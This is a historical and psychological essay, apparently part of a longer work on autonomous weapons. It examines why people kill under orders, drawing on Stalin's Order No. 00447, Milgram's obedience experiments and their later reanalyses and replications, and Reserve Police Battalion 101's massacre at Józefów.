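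Historians disagree about whether this pressure from below drove the terror. J. Arch Getty argues that regional party secretaries felt threatened by Stalin's plan for multi-candidate elections and pushed him into the mass operations to protect themselves. Khlevniuk (2015), in *Top Down vs. Bottom-up*, rejects this because he sees no evidence that Stalin intended to hold genuinely competitive elections or that the secretaries had the power to dictate terms to him, and no explanation of how mass arrests would have averted the danger.

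The figures mostly support Khlevniuk. Khrushchev's officials had registered 8,500 people for execution, but the order allowed the Moscow region only 5,000, according to the text in *Mass Repressions*, an extract published by Michigan State University. Western Siberia registered 10,924 and was allowed 5,000. The leadership in Moscow could and did refuse regional requests, at least at first, so it was making a choice when it later raised the limits. Jansen and Petrov also find that in most regions the number of victims kept to the quotas Moscow had approved.

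The ambition of regional chiefs still explains part of the death toll. A policy that one man starts can grow because thousands of subordinates see an advantage in it. If every chief had used his freedom to shoot fewer people than his quota, Stalin would have had to demand the killing region by region instead of approving it on request.

It is fairly clear that the mass executions under Order No. 00447 would not have happened without the order. Police and party officials had complained about returning kulaks for months, yet mass executions began only after Stalin's instruction of 2 July. Khlevniuk argues that the scale of the terror rose and fell with directives from the leadership, and that arrests would have declined without the mass operations. The killing ended when Stalin stopped it in November 1938, although the same officials and many of the people they regarded as enemies were still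 there.

### Leaders' fears and beliefs

A leader who plans an atrocity carefully may still be emotional or unreasonable. Stalin's fear of war had some basis, but there was little reason to think that former peasants and priests were part of a vast conspiracy. On a report about the Polish operation in September 1937, he wrote "Very good!" and told Yezhov to keep digging up "this Polish espionage mud". It is hard to tell now whether the note expressed hatred, fear or satisfaction at a job well done.

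The Wilson Quarterly's review of Valentino's book, *Final Solutions*, argues that he plays down nationalism, ethnic hatred, religious intolerance and racism. The reviewer cites the sociologist Max Weber's point that people can use rational means to pursue irrational ends. The Nazis planned the death camps meticulously, but their goal was a Europe without Jews, which no calculation of German interests required.

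The reviewer also denies that mass killing was always a last resort. The Ottoman government deported Armenians into the Syrian desert to kill them, not as an alternative to killing them, and the organisers of the Rwandan genocide tried to let no Tutsi escape. Order No. 00447 also supports this objection, because Stalin went from registering people to having them shot within weeks.

Ideology also affects which problems leaders see. Gregory points out that the order treated people as enemies because of who they were, even if they had served their sentences. In April Yezhov had described unemployed former prisoners as a problem of crime and employment, which suggested finding them jobs. By July, he and Stalin were treating many of the same people as a conspiracy against the state, which made killing look like a solution.

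These objections weaken the idea that leaders choose mass killing coolly after exhausting the alternatives, but they leave intact the broader point that leaders choose it. That point is what matters for the debate about autonomous weapons. Valentino's critic accepts it too, and concludes from the book that the best way to prevent mass murder is to remove the leaders likely to commit it.

The policy account can be too easy to confirm. Almost any killing by a government looks like a solution to some problem if the problem only has to exist in the leader's mind. The account is more informative when it makes predictions that could prove false, such as that governments will kill more civilians in guerrilla wars than in other wars. It is weakest when a historian starts with a massacre and infers a motive from it.

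### What the data leave out

Valentino's threshold of 50,000 deaths in five years may make leaders look more important than they are across all atrocities. Reaching it would take a hundred massacres the size of My Lai, at its highest unofficial count. Spontaneous killing will seldom add up to that much, while a government with police, trains and a budget can kill that many people in months. Killings above the threshold will therefore be mostly organised, whatever causes the smaller ones.

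The threshold also affects comparisons between wars. If researchers record only whether a war included a mass killing of that size, they group a war with forty massacres of a hundred people with wars that had none. The results can help explain why some wars become catastrophic, but they do little to explain why a platoon shoots its prisoners.

The death tolls are uncertain as well. *Victims of War*, The Wilson Quarterly's review of Downes's work, notes that nobody knows the civilian losses of the First World War even to the nearest million. The records are likely to understate unplanned killing, because small massacres in remote places are probably the easiest to miss, and a massacre that soldiers committed in a rage may leave no document at all. Planned killing can leave paperwork, so it is unsurprising that a bureaucracy carried out the best-documented case. The paperwork may still take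 decades to come out. Historians could trace Order No. 00447 in detail only after the Soviet archives opened in the early 1990s.

This bias affects counts of atrocities more than counts of victims. The death sentences under Order No. 00447 equal the toll of about 770 massacres the size of My Lai, or more than one a day for fifteen months. Enraged soldiers would have to commit an enormous number of unrecorded killings to match a few campaigns of that size. The order is evidence of how many people a single decision can kill, though not of how often leaders are responsible for atrocities.

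## What the obedience experiments show

Orders to kill, such as No. 00447, depend on people to carry them out. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, began his obedience experiments in 1961 to understand why so many people had carried out such orders in Nazi Germany. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he suggested that the policy of murdering millions might have begun in one person's mind, but that it needed a very large number of obedient people to carry it out. Unlike a historian, who can only study the killings that happened, Milgram could change parts of the situation and count how many people still obeyed.

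### The procedure

Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven, Connecticut, for what he told them was a study of memory. They included postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers. He paid each man $4.50 and said the money was his to keep whatever happened after he arrived.

Each man met two people at the laboratory. One was the experimenter, a stern man in a grey technician's coat, who was really a biology teacher. The other seemed to be a second volunteer, but he was a mild-mannered accountant whom Milgram had trained for the part. The two "volunteers" drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the real participant always got that role. The session then ran as follows:

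1. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. He said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.
2. The participant sat at a shock generator with 30 switches, which rose in steps of 15 volts from 15 to 450. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". He received a real shock of 45 volts as a sample.
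3. He read out pairs of words and tested whether the learner remembered them. For each wrong answer he had to announce the voltage and give a shock, moving up one switch every time.
4. The learner, who received no shocks at all, gave about three wrong answers for every right one. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that there was silence, which the experimenter told the participant to treat as a wrong answer.

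If the participant hesitated, the experimenter replied with up to four scripted "prods", always in the same order:

1. "Please continue", or "Please go on".
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

If the participant still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended. The experimenter could not punish him for refusing.

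Milgram had described the experiment to 14 psychology students and asked them how a hundred Americans would behave. None expected more than three to reach the maximum of 450 volts. In *The Perils of Obedience*, he recalls that the psychiatrists he consulted expected about one in a thousand to do so. In the experiment, all 40 men went to at least 300 volts. Five stopped there and nine more stopped by 375 volts. The other 26, or 65%, continued to 450 volts.

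Many participants were very distressed while they obeyed. They sweated, trembled, stuttered, groaned and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen laughed nervously, and three of those had uncontrollable fits of laughter. One observer watched a confident businessman become a twitching wreck within 20 minutes. He muttered "Oh God, let's stop it", but obeyed to the end.

### What raised and lowered obedience

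The 65% figure comes from one of the 23 versions of the experiment that Milgram ran. In the best-known version, the learner shouts and screams from the next room instead of pounding on the wall. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the original data sheets at Yale and combined the results in *Meta-Milgram*. The table gives some of their counts.

| What happened in this version | Gave the maximum shock | Share |
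|---|---|---|
| Learner pounds on the wall of the next room | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner shouts and screams in the next room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Experimenter leaves and can only be telephoned | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
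| Another teacher presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Participant chooses the shock level himself | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

The bottom row matters most for whether atrocities need an order. When participants chose the voltage themselves, only one in 40 went to the maximum. The men in the other versions therefore gave the highest shocks because somebody told them to, not because the experiment released a strong wish to hurt the learner.

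In one small version of the experiment, the experimenter told the participant to stop while the learner urged him to carry on, and all 20 participants stopped. An authority that can get people to hurt a stranger can apparently also get them to stop, much as Stalin ended the mass operations in 1938 with an order to the police.

Participants also obeyed far less when the victim was close to them, when the experimenter was out of the room, and when other people refused. The officer who tried in October 1941 to ignore an order until it arrived in writing was also dealing with an authority that was not in the room. Obedience rose most when somebody else pressed the switch. Nearly all participants were then willing to read out the questions, without which there would have been no shocks.

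The percentages for individual versions are less exact than they look. Milgram once ran the same script twice with different actors, and 26 of 40 participants obeyed with the first pair while 20 of 40 obeyed with the second. With groups this small, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Small differences between versions are therefore weak evidence, including the drop to 19 of 40 when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport. Haslam and colleagues analysed all the versions together and found no reliable effect of the setting, although textbooks often cite Bridgeport as proof that a prestigious setting increases obedience.

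Across the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts, 323 of 740 participants (43.6%) went that far, so most refused at some point. This average doesn't estimate how obedient people are in general, because it depends on which versions Milgram happened to run, and more versions with rebellious colleagues would have lowered it. It does show that the famous 65% is near the upper end of what he found.

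However, a person who wants to organise a killing doesn't need most people to obey. If 43.6% of the available people will obey, he has to approach about 2.3 people for each one he recruits. Even if only 30% will, as when participants had to hold the learner's hand, he has to approach only about 3.3. High refusal rates stop him only if he runs out of people or the refusers influence the rest.

### Replications

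Modern ethical rules prevent researchers from repeating Milgram's full procedure, so the psychologist Jerry Burger stopped his participants at 150 volts in a replication published in 2009. The learner first demands to be released at that voltage in the versions where he speaks. According to The Artful Parent's *In 1961 40 ordinary people were asked by a man* (2026), 70% of Burger's participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent version.

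Burger reasoned that people who continue past 150 volts usually continue to the end. Milgram's results roughly support this. In his versions with shouted protests, roughly 33 of 40 participants went past 150 volts and 25 or 26 reached 450, so a little over three-quarters of those who ignored the first demand went all the way. If the same proportion of Burger's participants had done so, about 54% would have reached the maximum. That figure is an extrapolation, because Burger's design could not observe who would have dropped out later.

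The Polish psychologists Tomasz Grzyb and Dariusz Doliński, whose group published its own replication in 2017, have since used Burger's shortened procedure to look for ways to reduce obedience. In one experiment they led participants to believe that the learner shared their values, and obedience fell. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) reports that participants who had first taught the learner needed more prompting than those who only tested and punished him. These results agree with Milgram's low obedience rate when the learner was a friend or relative, and with Browning's emphasis on victims whom killers see as outsiders. The sex of the person in charge seems to matter little. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication of the Milgram* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which people followed a woman's harmful instructions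 as readily as a man's.

### Did the participants believe it?

Going to 450 volts would be weak evidence of obedience if participants suspected that the shocks were fake. Milgram was confident that they believed the shocks were real. When he asked them afterwards how painful the last shocks had been, on a scale where 14 meant "Extremely painful", the average answer was 13.42.

The archive at Yale contains evidence against Milgram that he never published. His assistant, Taketo Murata, had compared the shocks that believers and doubters gave. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) reanalysed this comparison in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*. In 18 of the 23 versions, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts, which suggests that belief made people more likely to stop.

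Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz analysed recordings of 91 conversations that Milgram's staff held with participants immediately after the sessions. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) reports that most of the obedient participants justified continuing by saying they thought the learner was not really being harmed.

There are two problems with taking these statements at face value. First, people who have just given a stranger 450 volts have a motive to say they never believed the shocks were real, just as defendants in war crimes trials have a motive to say they had no choice. If some participants talked themselves into doubt afterwards, their doubt was a result of obeying, not the reason they obeyed. Second, "not really harmed" is ambiguous. The experimenter had told participants that the shocks were painful but caused no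 lasting damage, so a participant who trusted him could believe the shocks were real and still say that nobody was harmed.

Participants also trembled and begged to stop, which makes it hard to believe that most of them had seen through the deception. Those who doubted the shocks were real probably inflated Milgram's obedience rates, perhaps substantially, but many who believed in the shocks probably still gave them.

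For massacres, the doubters are less relevant than the participants who trusted the experimenter's assurance that the shocks would cause no tissue damage. Organisers of killings also give their subordinates reasons to think their actions are less terrible than they look. But a man who shoots people at the edge of a pit cannot believe that he is not injuring them.

### How closely they followed the experimenter

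The tapes also show that "obedience" in these experiments could include resistance. *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light on Stanley Milgram's famous obedience* (Dolan, 2016) describes a study of 117 recorded participants, which found that those who obeyed to the end had also objected to the experimenter but did not persist.

David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 sessions and checked whether participants did everything the experimenter had asked. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to complete five steps:

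1. Read the question.
2. Judge the answer.
3. Announce the voltage.
4. Press the switch.
5. Read out the correct answer.

Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports that none of the fully obedient participants followed the experimental procedure throughout. They pressed the switch every time but skipped or spoiled another step in 48.4% of the sequences. Most often, they read out the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it. Participants who eventually quit broke the rules in 30.6% of the sequences they completed.

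Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the memory experiment collapsed and left only unauthorised violence, which the experimenter allowed by saying nothing. His silence resembles tacit permission in an army. But timing may explain part of the difference between the two groups. Rule-breaking increased once the learner began protesting, and people who quit missed the late, chaotic part of the session, so their average rate of rule-breaking would be lower even if they had been no more careful than the others. It is also unclear from the tapes why people skipped steps. They might have stopped caring about the experiment or been too upset to do it properly.

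Kaposi (2021), in *Please continue*, used 140 recorded sessions and found that when participants hesitated, "Please continue" was by far the experimenter's most common prod and almost always worked. When the experimenter tried to argue, participants tended to leave at once. The fourth prod, the only one that told participants they had no choice, was the least effective. According to Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, everyone who heard it stopped.

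Some psychologists go too far in taking this as proof that the experiments are not about obeying orders at all. The experimenter used the prods in sequence, so only people who had just resisted the first three heard the fourth. They were the most determined to stop, and almost anything he said to them would probably have failed. A fair comparison would use different prods on similar people at the same point in the session. The instruction to raise the voltage after every mistake was also an order, and participants followed it without needing to hear it again.

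The tapes show that Milgram's participants needed only a polite phrase from a man who had no power over them to keep obeying, which rules out bullying as the explanation.

### Engaged followership

In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram settled on the "agentic state" as his explanation. People in this state stop seeing themselves as responsible for what they do and carry out somebody else's wishes. According to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, this explanation has come to look less and less convincing. Everyone in a given version of the experiment faced the same authority, so the agentic state does not explain why some of them refused.

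The main rival explanation is engaged followership, the theory that people follow instructions to harm others because they identify with the authority's cause. Its leading advocates are the psychologists Alex Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher. In the University of Queensland's *Just following orders?* (2014), Haslam says that people who harm others are not "zombies" but see themselves as part of a worthwhile project. On this view, Milgram's participants gave the shocks because they believed they were helping important scientific research, and they stopped when they began to feel more loyalty to the learner than to the experimenter.

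The theory explains much of the table. It predicts that participants would identify more with the learner when he was closer and less with science when the experimenter was away. It also explains why a request in the name of the experiment worked better than a bare command. To test the theory, Reicher and Haslam asked psychologists and students to judge how strongly participants in 15 of the versions would have identified with the experimenter and with the learner. Their judgements matched the obedience rates fairly well. But the raters were guessing how other people felt decades earlier, and the psychologists among them had probably read about Milgram's results.

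Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, extend the argument to the Holocaust. They cite historians who found that Adolf Eichmann and other Nazi officials knew what they were doing, believed in it, and were inventive in finding and killing their victims. If so, these officials were committed followers of a cause. This part of the case is persuasive, because people who merely follow orders don't show initiative.

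Engaged followership has done less well as an explanation of what happened in Milgram's laboratory. The British Psychological Society reports that Hollander and Turowetz found little evidence for it in the conversations after the sessions, where participants rarely cited a commitment to science to explain their behavior. Kaposi and Sumeghy's result is also hard to reconcile with it, since people devoted to research on memory would not be expected to read questions over the learner's screams.

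The most direct test of the theory that people obey because they identify with the experimenter is Le and Caspar's *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms* (2026). They ordered participants to give real, mildly painful shocks to another person and measured how strongly each participant identified with the experimenter. People who identified more were no less likely to refuse. Several earlier studies with the same method also found no relationship, or found one that disappeared after controlling for other factors. Le and Caspar suggest that the studies supporting the theory may have relied on unusually similar people, such as psychologists, first-year psychology students and professional actors.

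Their method is weak on this point because giving a mild shock to a consenting stranger may not require much commitment to a cause. Identification may matter only when an authority asks for something much worse.

What leaders need from the people who carry out their orders depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If people have to identify with a cause before they will kill for it, a leader has to win them over first, and a population that does not believe him limits what he can do. If a polite request is usually enough, he needs far less from them. In both cases he depends on people's cooperation, whereas an obedient machine would not need to be persuaded or asked more than once.

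### How orders change what people feel

Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist at Ghent University, designed her method because measuring brain activity requires many repeated decisions, and Milgram's participants decide to stop at most once. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, a review of her 2024 book *Just Following Orders*, describes the procedure. Two strangers sit facing each other, and one of them, the "agent", can press a button that gives the other a real, painful shock and earns the agent five pence. A second button does nothing. In some rounds, the agent chooses freely 60 times. In others, an experimenter stands beside the table and orders each press, usually asking for 30 shocks. The two participants swap roles halfway through. Caspar explains the procedure to both of them in advance.

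Caspar measured people's sense of control over their actions by asking them to estimate the time between pressing a button and hearing a tone. People judge this interval to be shorter when they meant to act than when something moved their finger for them. Caspar's participants judged it to be longer under orders than when they chose freely, as if they were less the cause of what happened. In questionnaires, they also reported feeling less responsible.

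In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), Caspar adds that obeying weakens people's guilt and their empathy for the victim's pain. When people obey an order to hurt someone, recordings of their brain activity show a weaker signal that researchers associate with inner conflict than when they decide for themselves. People with a stronger signal before acting are more likely to refuse.

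If these findings apply outside the laboratory, an order may reduce a soldier's compassion rather than simply overrule it. That would complicate the idea that compassion holds soldiers back.

Of about 800 people Caspar had tested by 2021, 27 disobeyed, or about 3%, 21 of them because they did not want to hurt the other person. Even after removing the payment, she had great difficulty getting disobedience up to 30%. These figures are not comparable with Milgram's, because a brief shock that the victim has agreed to is a much smaller wrong than 450 volts to a man who has stopped answering.

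Lawfare's reviewer raises other doubts. The agents had received shocks themselves or were about to, so giving them may have felt fair. Those who were victims first gave more shocks if they had received more. In the first study both the experimenter and the participants were women, and some participants may have wanted to help a young researcher get her results. Participants also judged the interval to be longer when they were ordered not to give a shock, so the measure seems to reflect being told what to do, whether or not the act is harmful. Le and Caspar accept that the effect also appears in neutral tasks, though it is smaller.

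Caspar says that explaining obedience does not excuse it. Her measurements cannot show whether obedience excuses a killing, because a soldier who feels less responsible for it may be just as responsible as before.

### From an hour in a laboratory to months of killing

Milgram thought his results applied to massacres. Blass (1999) quotes an interview in which Milgram said that if someone set up death camps in the United States, there would be enough people to staff them. That is a large claim to base on single sessions that lasted under an hour.

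Some differences between the laboratory and a massacre suggest that Milgram's figures overstate how often people would obey in a massacre. Milgram listed several of these differences. His participants trusted Yale, believed the research was worthwhile, and thought the learner had volunteered and had lost a fair draw. They had little time to think and nobody to talk to. Members of a killing unit know that the victims have not volunteered and will die. They also have nights to think about what they did and comrades to discuss it with.

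Other differences suggest that the figures are too low. A participant who refused lost nothing, not even his $4.50, whereas a soldier has had months of training in obedience and may fear punishment or the contempt of his unit. Milgram's participants had no reason to hate the learner, but a killer may have heard for years that his victims are dangerous or less than human. The experiments also didn't test the effect of repetition. If violence comes to seem normal with practice, as it did for the former fighters in Congo, killers may tremble and groan like the participants at Yale when a massacre begins but stop as it goes on. Browning had to address all of these differences when he drew on Milgram to explain the policemen he studied.

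Milgram's participants pressed a switch rather than using a weapon, usually without seeing the victim, which is closer to bombing than to shooting people at arm's length. Shooting at that range more closely resembles the version in which participants held the victim's hand to the shock plate, where 30% obeyed.

The orders also differ in form. Milgram's experimenter told people exactly what to do. The psychologist Sophie Richardot compared orders in the German war against the Soviet Union, at My Lai, and in Afghanistan and Iraq, and found that superiors who wanted crimes committed often used code words or left the order incomplete, according to Pacific Standard's *What Makes Normal People Commit War Crimes?*. When Milgram's experimenter let participants choose the voltage, hardly any went to the maximum. If vague hints are enough to start a massacre, the people who act on them must have something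 that Milgram's volunteers lacked, such as hatred, ambition or a shared idea of what the superior wants.

Obedience explains little about the Soviet quotas. Milgram's participants gave mild shocks when they chose the level themselves. Obedience can explain why the men in the execution squads fired, but not why their superiors kept asking Moscow for higher limits.

Refusing was also more effective in the laboratory than at My Lai. A participant who walked out ended the session, and the learner was safe, whereas Dursi's refusal saved nobody.

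### Distress without defiance

The experiments are most useful for judging the claim that human emotion protects civilians. Critics of autonomous weapons often say that soldiers, unlike machines, can feel pity. Milgram's participants visibly felt something close to intense pity, and many of them still went on giving shocks. Meadlo cried while he fired at My Lai. Many people felt distress that should have stopped them, but endured it until the task was over.

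Feeling for the victim did lead some participants to stop. When the learner was in the next room, 25 of 40 participants obeyed to the end, but when they had to hold his hand to the shock plate, only 12 of 40 did. Closeness to the victim therefore changed the behavior of about a third of participants, and an army that replaced soldiers with machines would lose those people. Yet 12 participants still held a screaming man's hand to the plate up to 450 volts, and obedience fell much further when two other teachers refused to continue. People seem to act on their distress more readily when someone else has done so first.

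Autonomous weapons would also change what the remaining humans do. Those who choose the targets or launch the weapon would be in a position like that of the teacher in Milgram's experiment who read out the questions while somebody else pressed the switch. In that arrangement, 37 of 40 people went along to the end, the least refusal in any that Milgram tried. The comparison is imperfect because it rests on one group and because people who launch a weapon know that they are starting an attack.

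## German police and army units ordered to shoot civilians

On 13 July 1942 a German police major ordered his battalion to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, and then offered to excuse men who did not feel up to it. In Milgram's experiments, by contrast, the experimenter eventually told participants who kept hesitating that they had no choice. The battalion's behaviour is some of the best evidence on why people kill when they are under orders but not under threat.

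The unit was Reserve Police Battalion 101, which Browning studied in *Ordinary Men*. Historians know a great deal about it because investigators in Hamburg interrogated 210 of its former members in the 1960s and early 1970s. In *One Day in Jozefow*, Browning uses those interrogations to reconstruct the massacre.

### The men

At least three-quarters of the Jews who would die in the Holocaust were still alive in March 1942, and about the same share were dead eleven months later. The killing was centred in Poland, but the German army was fighting in Russia and could spare almost nobody for it. Odilo Globocnik, the SS and police leader in the Lublin district, had orders to clear the ghettos but no troops. He used Ukrainian, Lithuanian and Latvian auxiliaries, whom the SS had recruited from prisoner-of-war camps and trained at the Trawniki camp. He also used battalions of the Order Police, which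 included Germany's ordinary city and rural police.

Battalion 101 had about 500 men. Their average age was 39, and the army considered most of them too old for the front. More than 60% were working-class, and the largest groups among these were dockers and lorry drivers. About 35% were salesmen or office workers. Most came from Hamburg, one of the least Nazi cities in Germany, and had grown up before Hitler took power, though a quarter had joined his party by 1942. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was a 53-year-old career policeman, and the men called him "Papa Trapp". His two captains, both SS officers in their late twenties, despised him as weak.

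Browning argues that nobody looking for mass murderers would have picked these men. They got the task because no other kind of unit was available behind the lines.

Some of the men at Józefów had already taken part in persecution. According to the Holocaust Historical Society's *German Police Battalion 101*, the battalion expelled almost 37,000 people from annexed western Poland in 1940, then guarded the Łódź ghetto under a standing order to shoot Jews who came too close to the fence. The police largely rebuilt the unit afterwards, so many of the men at Józefów may have had no part in this. But some had guarded the building in Hamburg where the city's Jews had to gather for deportation in the autumn of 1941, and a few had escorted the trains.

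### Józefów

Trapp received his orders around 11 July. The battalion was to send the young Jewish men of Józefów to a labour camp. The railway line to the Sobibor death camp was out of service, so the battalion was to shoot the town's other Jews on the spot, about 1,500 women, children and old people. When Trapp told his officers the next day, a reserve lieutenant named Buchmann, who owned a timber business, said that he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children. He was assigned to escort the labourers to Lublin instead.

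The other men did not yet know what they were going to do when they left in trucks at about two in the morning. They reached the village at dawn, and Trapp gathered them in a half-circle. Close to tears, he said that he disliked the order but that it came from above, and that it might help them to remember the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. Two witnesses recalled him adding that the Jews of the village had supported the partisans. Although he disliked the order himself, Trapp thought his men needed a grievance to carry it out.

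Then Trapp told them that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out. After a few moments one man did, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others came forward and handed in their rifles. Together they made up less than 3% of the battalion. The low number does not reflect willingness alone, because Trapp had addressed the offer to the older men and everyone had only moments to decide.

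The policemen then drove the Jews to the marketplace. They had orders to shoot infants and anyone too frail to walk there. Most of the men apparently shot the old and the sick but avoided shooting infants. No officer intervened, though one later warned his men that they would have to be more energetic.

Meanwhile the battalion's doctor taught men from 1st Company to aim by placing a fixed bayonet against the victim's back. As each truckload reached the forest, every policeman paired off with one person and walked them into the trees. He made the victim lie face down and fired on the first sergeant's signal. Trapp stayed in the village and spent much of the day weeping and complaining about his orders. No witness remembered seeing him at the shooting site, and the men resented his absence.

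Men could still get out of the shooting, depending on whom they asked. The captain of 1st Company curtly refused several men, while his first sergeant gave others guard duty and released the older men around midday. By mid-morning the officers saw that they would not finish before dark, so they ordered 2nd Company into the forest too. At least one sergeant repeated Trapp's offer to his men, and none of them accepted.

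Many found less open ways to avoid shooting. Some stayed near the trucks and looked busy, and others deliberately fired past their victims. One man shot an old woman and could not go on. Another asked to stop when he discovered that his second victim was a German woman from Kassel who was there with her daughter. A third lasted until the fourth round, then ran into the woods, vomited and stayed away for hours. Officers who noticed generally excused these men, and someone passed round vodka.

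Most of the shooters continued until dusk and lost count of the people they had killed. Back at their quarters they ate almost nothing and drank heavily, and one woke from a nightmare firing his gun into the ceiling.

Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of the battalion did not become killers. A larger share, roughly a third, stopped before the end in the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, even though Trapp had made refusing easier than Milgram did. But Milgram's participants were alone with the experimenter, whereas each policeman was surrounded by hundreds of comrades who did not refuse.

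Refusal at this level did almost nothing to help the victims. If a fifth of a firing squad drops out, each remaining man has to shoot 25% more people to kill the same number. If a tenth drops out, each has to shoot 11% more. The officers had already made up for a larger shortage of shooters that morning by sending for another company.

### How killing became easier

By Browning's count, the battalion took part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews and deporting another 45,000 to the gas chambers at Treblinka in sixteen months. Józefów accounted for about 4% of the shootings. The 38,000 includes people killed in massacres where other units fired. At Majdanek, a concentration camp outside Lublin, Battalion 101 lined the road in November 1943 while roughly 18,000 Jews assembled, and the Security Police supplied the shooters.

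Within weeks of Józefów, the battalion's superiors had changed how the shootings were organized. On 17 August 1942 its 2nd Company rounded up 1,700 Jews at Łomazy, but fifty Trawniki auxiliaries were supposed to shoot them. According to the Holocaust Historical Society, the auxiliaries stopped to eat and drink vodka before they began, and became too drunk to finish. The policemen had to take over, this time in squads of eight to ten, each relieved after five or six shots. After about two hours the auxiliaries recovered and resumed shooting.

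At Łomazy, policemen were no longer paired with the people they were about to kill. Browning also finds that later massacres were much easier for the men who had shot all day at Józefów. The procedure changed as the men gained experience of killing, so it is impossible to say how much each made the killing easier.

Deportation moved most of the killing out of the policemen's sight. On 25 and 26 August, parts of the battalion helped send 11,000 Jews from the town of Międzyrzec to Treblinka, more than seven times as many people as had died at Józefów. Guards shot people who could not keep up, left their bodies along the road to the station, and packed 120 to 140 people into each railway car. But the auxiliaries did much of the beating and shooting during the round-up, while many policemen stood in the cordon.

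Decades later, the men still could not hide their horror when they described the shootings at Józefów. They described the deportations with considerable detachment, and routinely said that they had only been in the cordon. Most of them apparently found it unbearable to shoot people at close range. If their horror had been at killing itself, the deportations should have troubled them too, unless they managed not to think about where the trains were going.

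Officers also stopped relying on reluctant men. For small shootings they asked for volunteers or picked men they knew to be willing. They mostly left known non-shooters out of the "Jew hunts", patrols that searched the forests for people who had escaped the round-ups and shot them on the spot. Some officers deliberately put a non-shooter in a firing squad, and sometimes he gave in and shot. But the battalion could usually carry out its killings without making every man take part, and within months many who had been horrified in July were volunteering casually.

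### Browning's explanation

Browning first rules out the explanations that perpetrators and some historians have preferred. Fear of punishment cannot explain the unit's killings, because its commander offered exemptions and no defendant in the postwar trials ever documented a severe punishment for refusing to kill civilians. Combat had not brutalized the men, because few of them had seen any.

Browning also thinks propaganda explains less than people assume, and he checked the police force's own teaching materials. About 200 issues of its weekly circulars from 1940 to 1944 gave relatively little space to Jews. The most thorough pamphlet on race appeared only in 1943, after the battalion had killed or deported nearly all the Jews in its area. None of the surviving material prepared policemen to shoot Jewish women and children, though instructions for fighting partisans told them to be ruthless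 with "suspects". Years of propaganda had still affected the policemen. One lieutenant admitted to "a certain aversion" to Jews, which Browning calls an extraordinary understatement.

That leaves conformity as the most important factor. The battalion had been ordered to kill the Jews of Józefów, but individual policemen could decline, so anyone who stepped out left the work to his comrades. He risked being shunned by the only company he had in a hostile country. He might also seem to think he was better than the others. Most of the men who did not shoot therefore said they were too weak to kill, which avoided criticising anyone and implied that killing took strength.

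The main evidence for conformity is that some of the killers admitted to it. One said he had not wanted his comrades to think him a coward. Browning gives such admissions extra weight because, as Milgram pointed out, people prefer to say they obeyed, since obedience seems to relieve them of responsibility and conformity does not.

Careerism is a weaker part of the argument because the evidence comes mostly from men who did not shoot. Buchmann and a craftsman with his own business both said that they could refuse because they did not need a career in the police. However, Buchmann was reluctant to help convict his former comrades and may have stressed his financial independence to avoid saying anything harsher about them. Captain Wolfgang Hoffmann's behaviour is better evidence. He developed severe stomach cramps, which Browning thinks the killings at least partly caused, and hid them from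 his superiors to keep his command.

Authority also mattered, though in a different form from the one Milgram tested. Trapp was a weak authority who wept and excused men from the shooting, but he invoked a much stronger one when he said the order came from the very top. His men may also have taken part because they were fond of him. The interrogation records are not enough to separate these motives, and Browning does not claim they are. He argues that the distance war and racism had created between the policemen and the Jews underlay all of them.

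### Goldhagen's explanation

Daniel Goldhagen's *Hitler's Willing Executioners*, which draws partly on the same battalion, gives one cause where Browning gives several. *The "Willing Executioners"/"Ordinary Men" Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996) sets out both sides. Goldhagen argues that a hatred he calls "eliminationist antisemitism" had become normal in German culture by the early twentieth century. Germans who shared it believed that Jews were powerful and evil by nature and that Germany had to get rid of them. In his view, the killers shared this belief and so thought the killing was right. He also argues that because the killers were ordinary Germans, the vast majority of other Germans would have done the same.

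Goldhagen uses the choice that Trapp gave his men as evidence for his own case. Officers in at least nine police battalions told their men that they did not have to kill, and most killed anyway. He also cites a member of Battalion 101 who testified that so many men volunteered for executions, including at Józefów, that some had to stay behind. Other policemen hung up photographs of the battalion's operations and ordered copies as souvenirs, which Goldhagen thinks reluctant killers would not have done.

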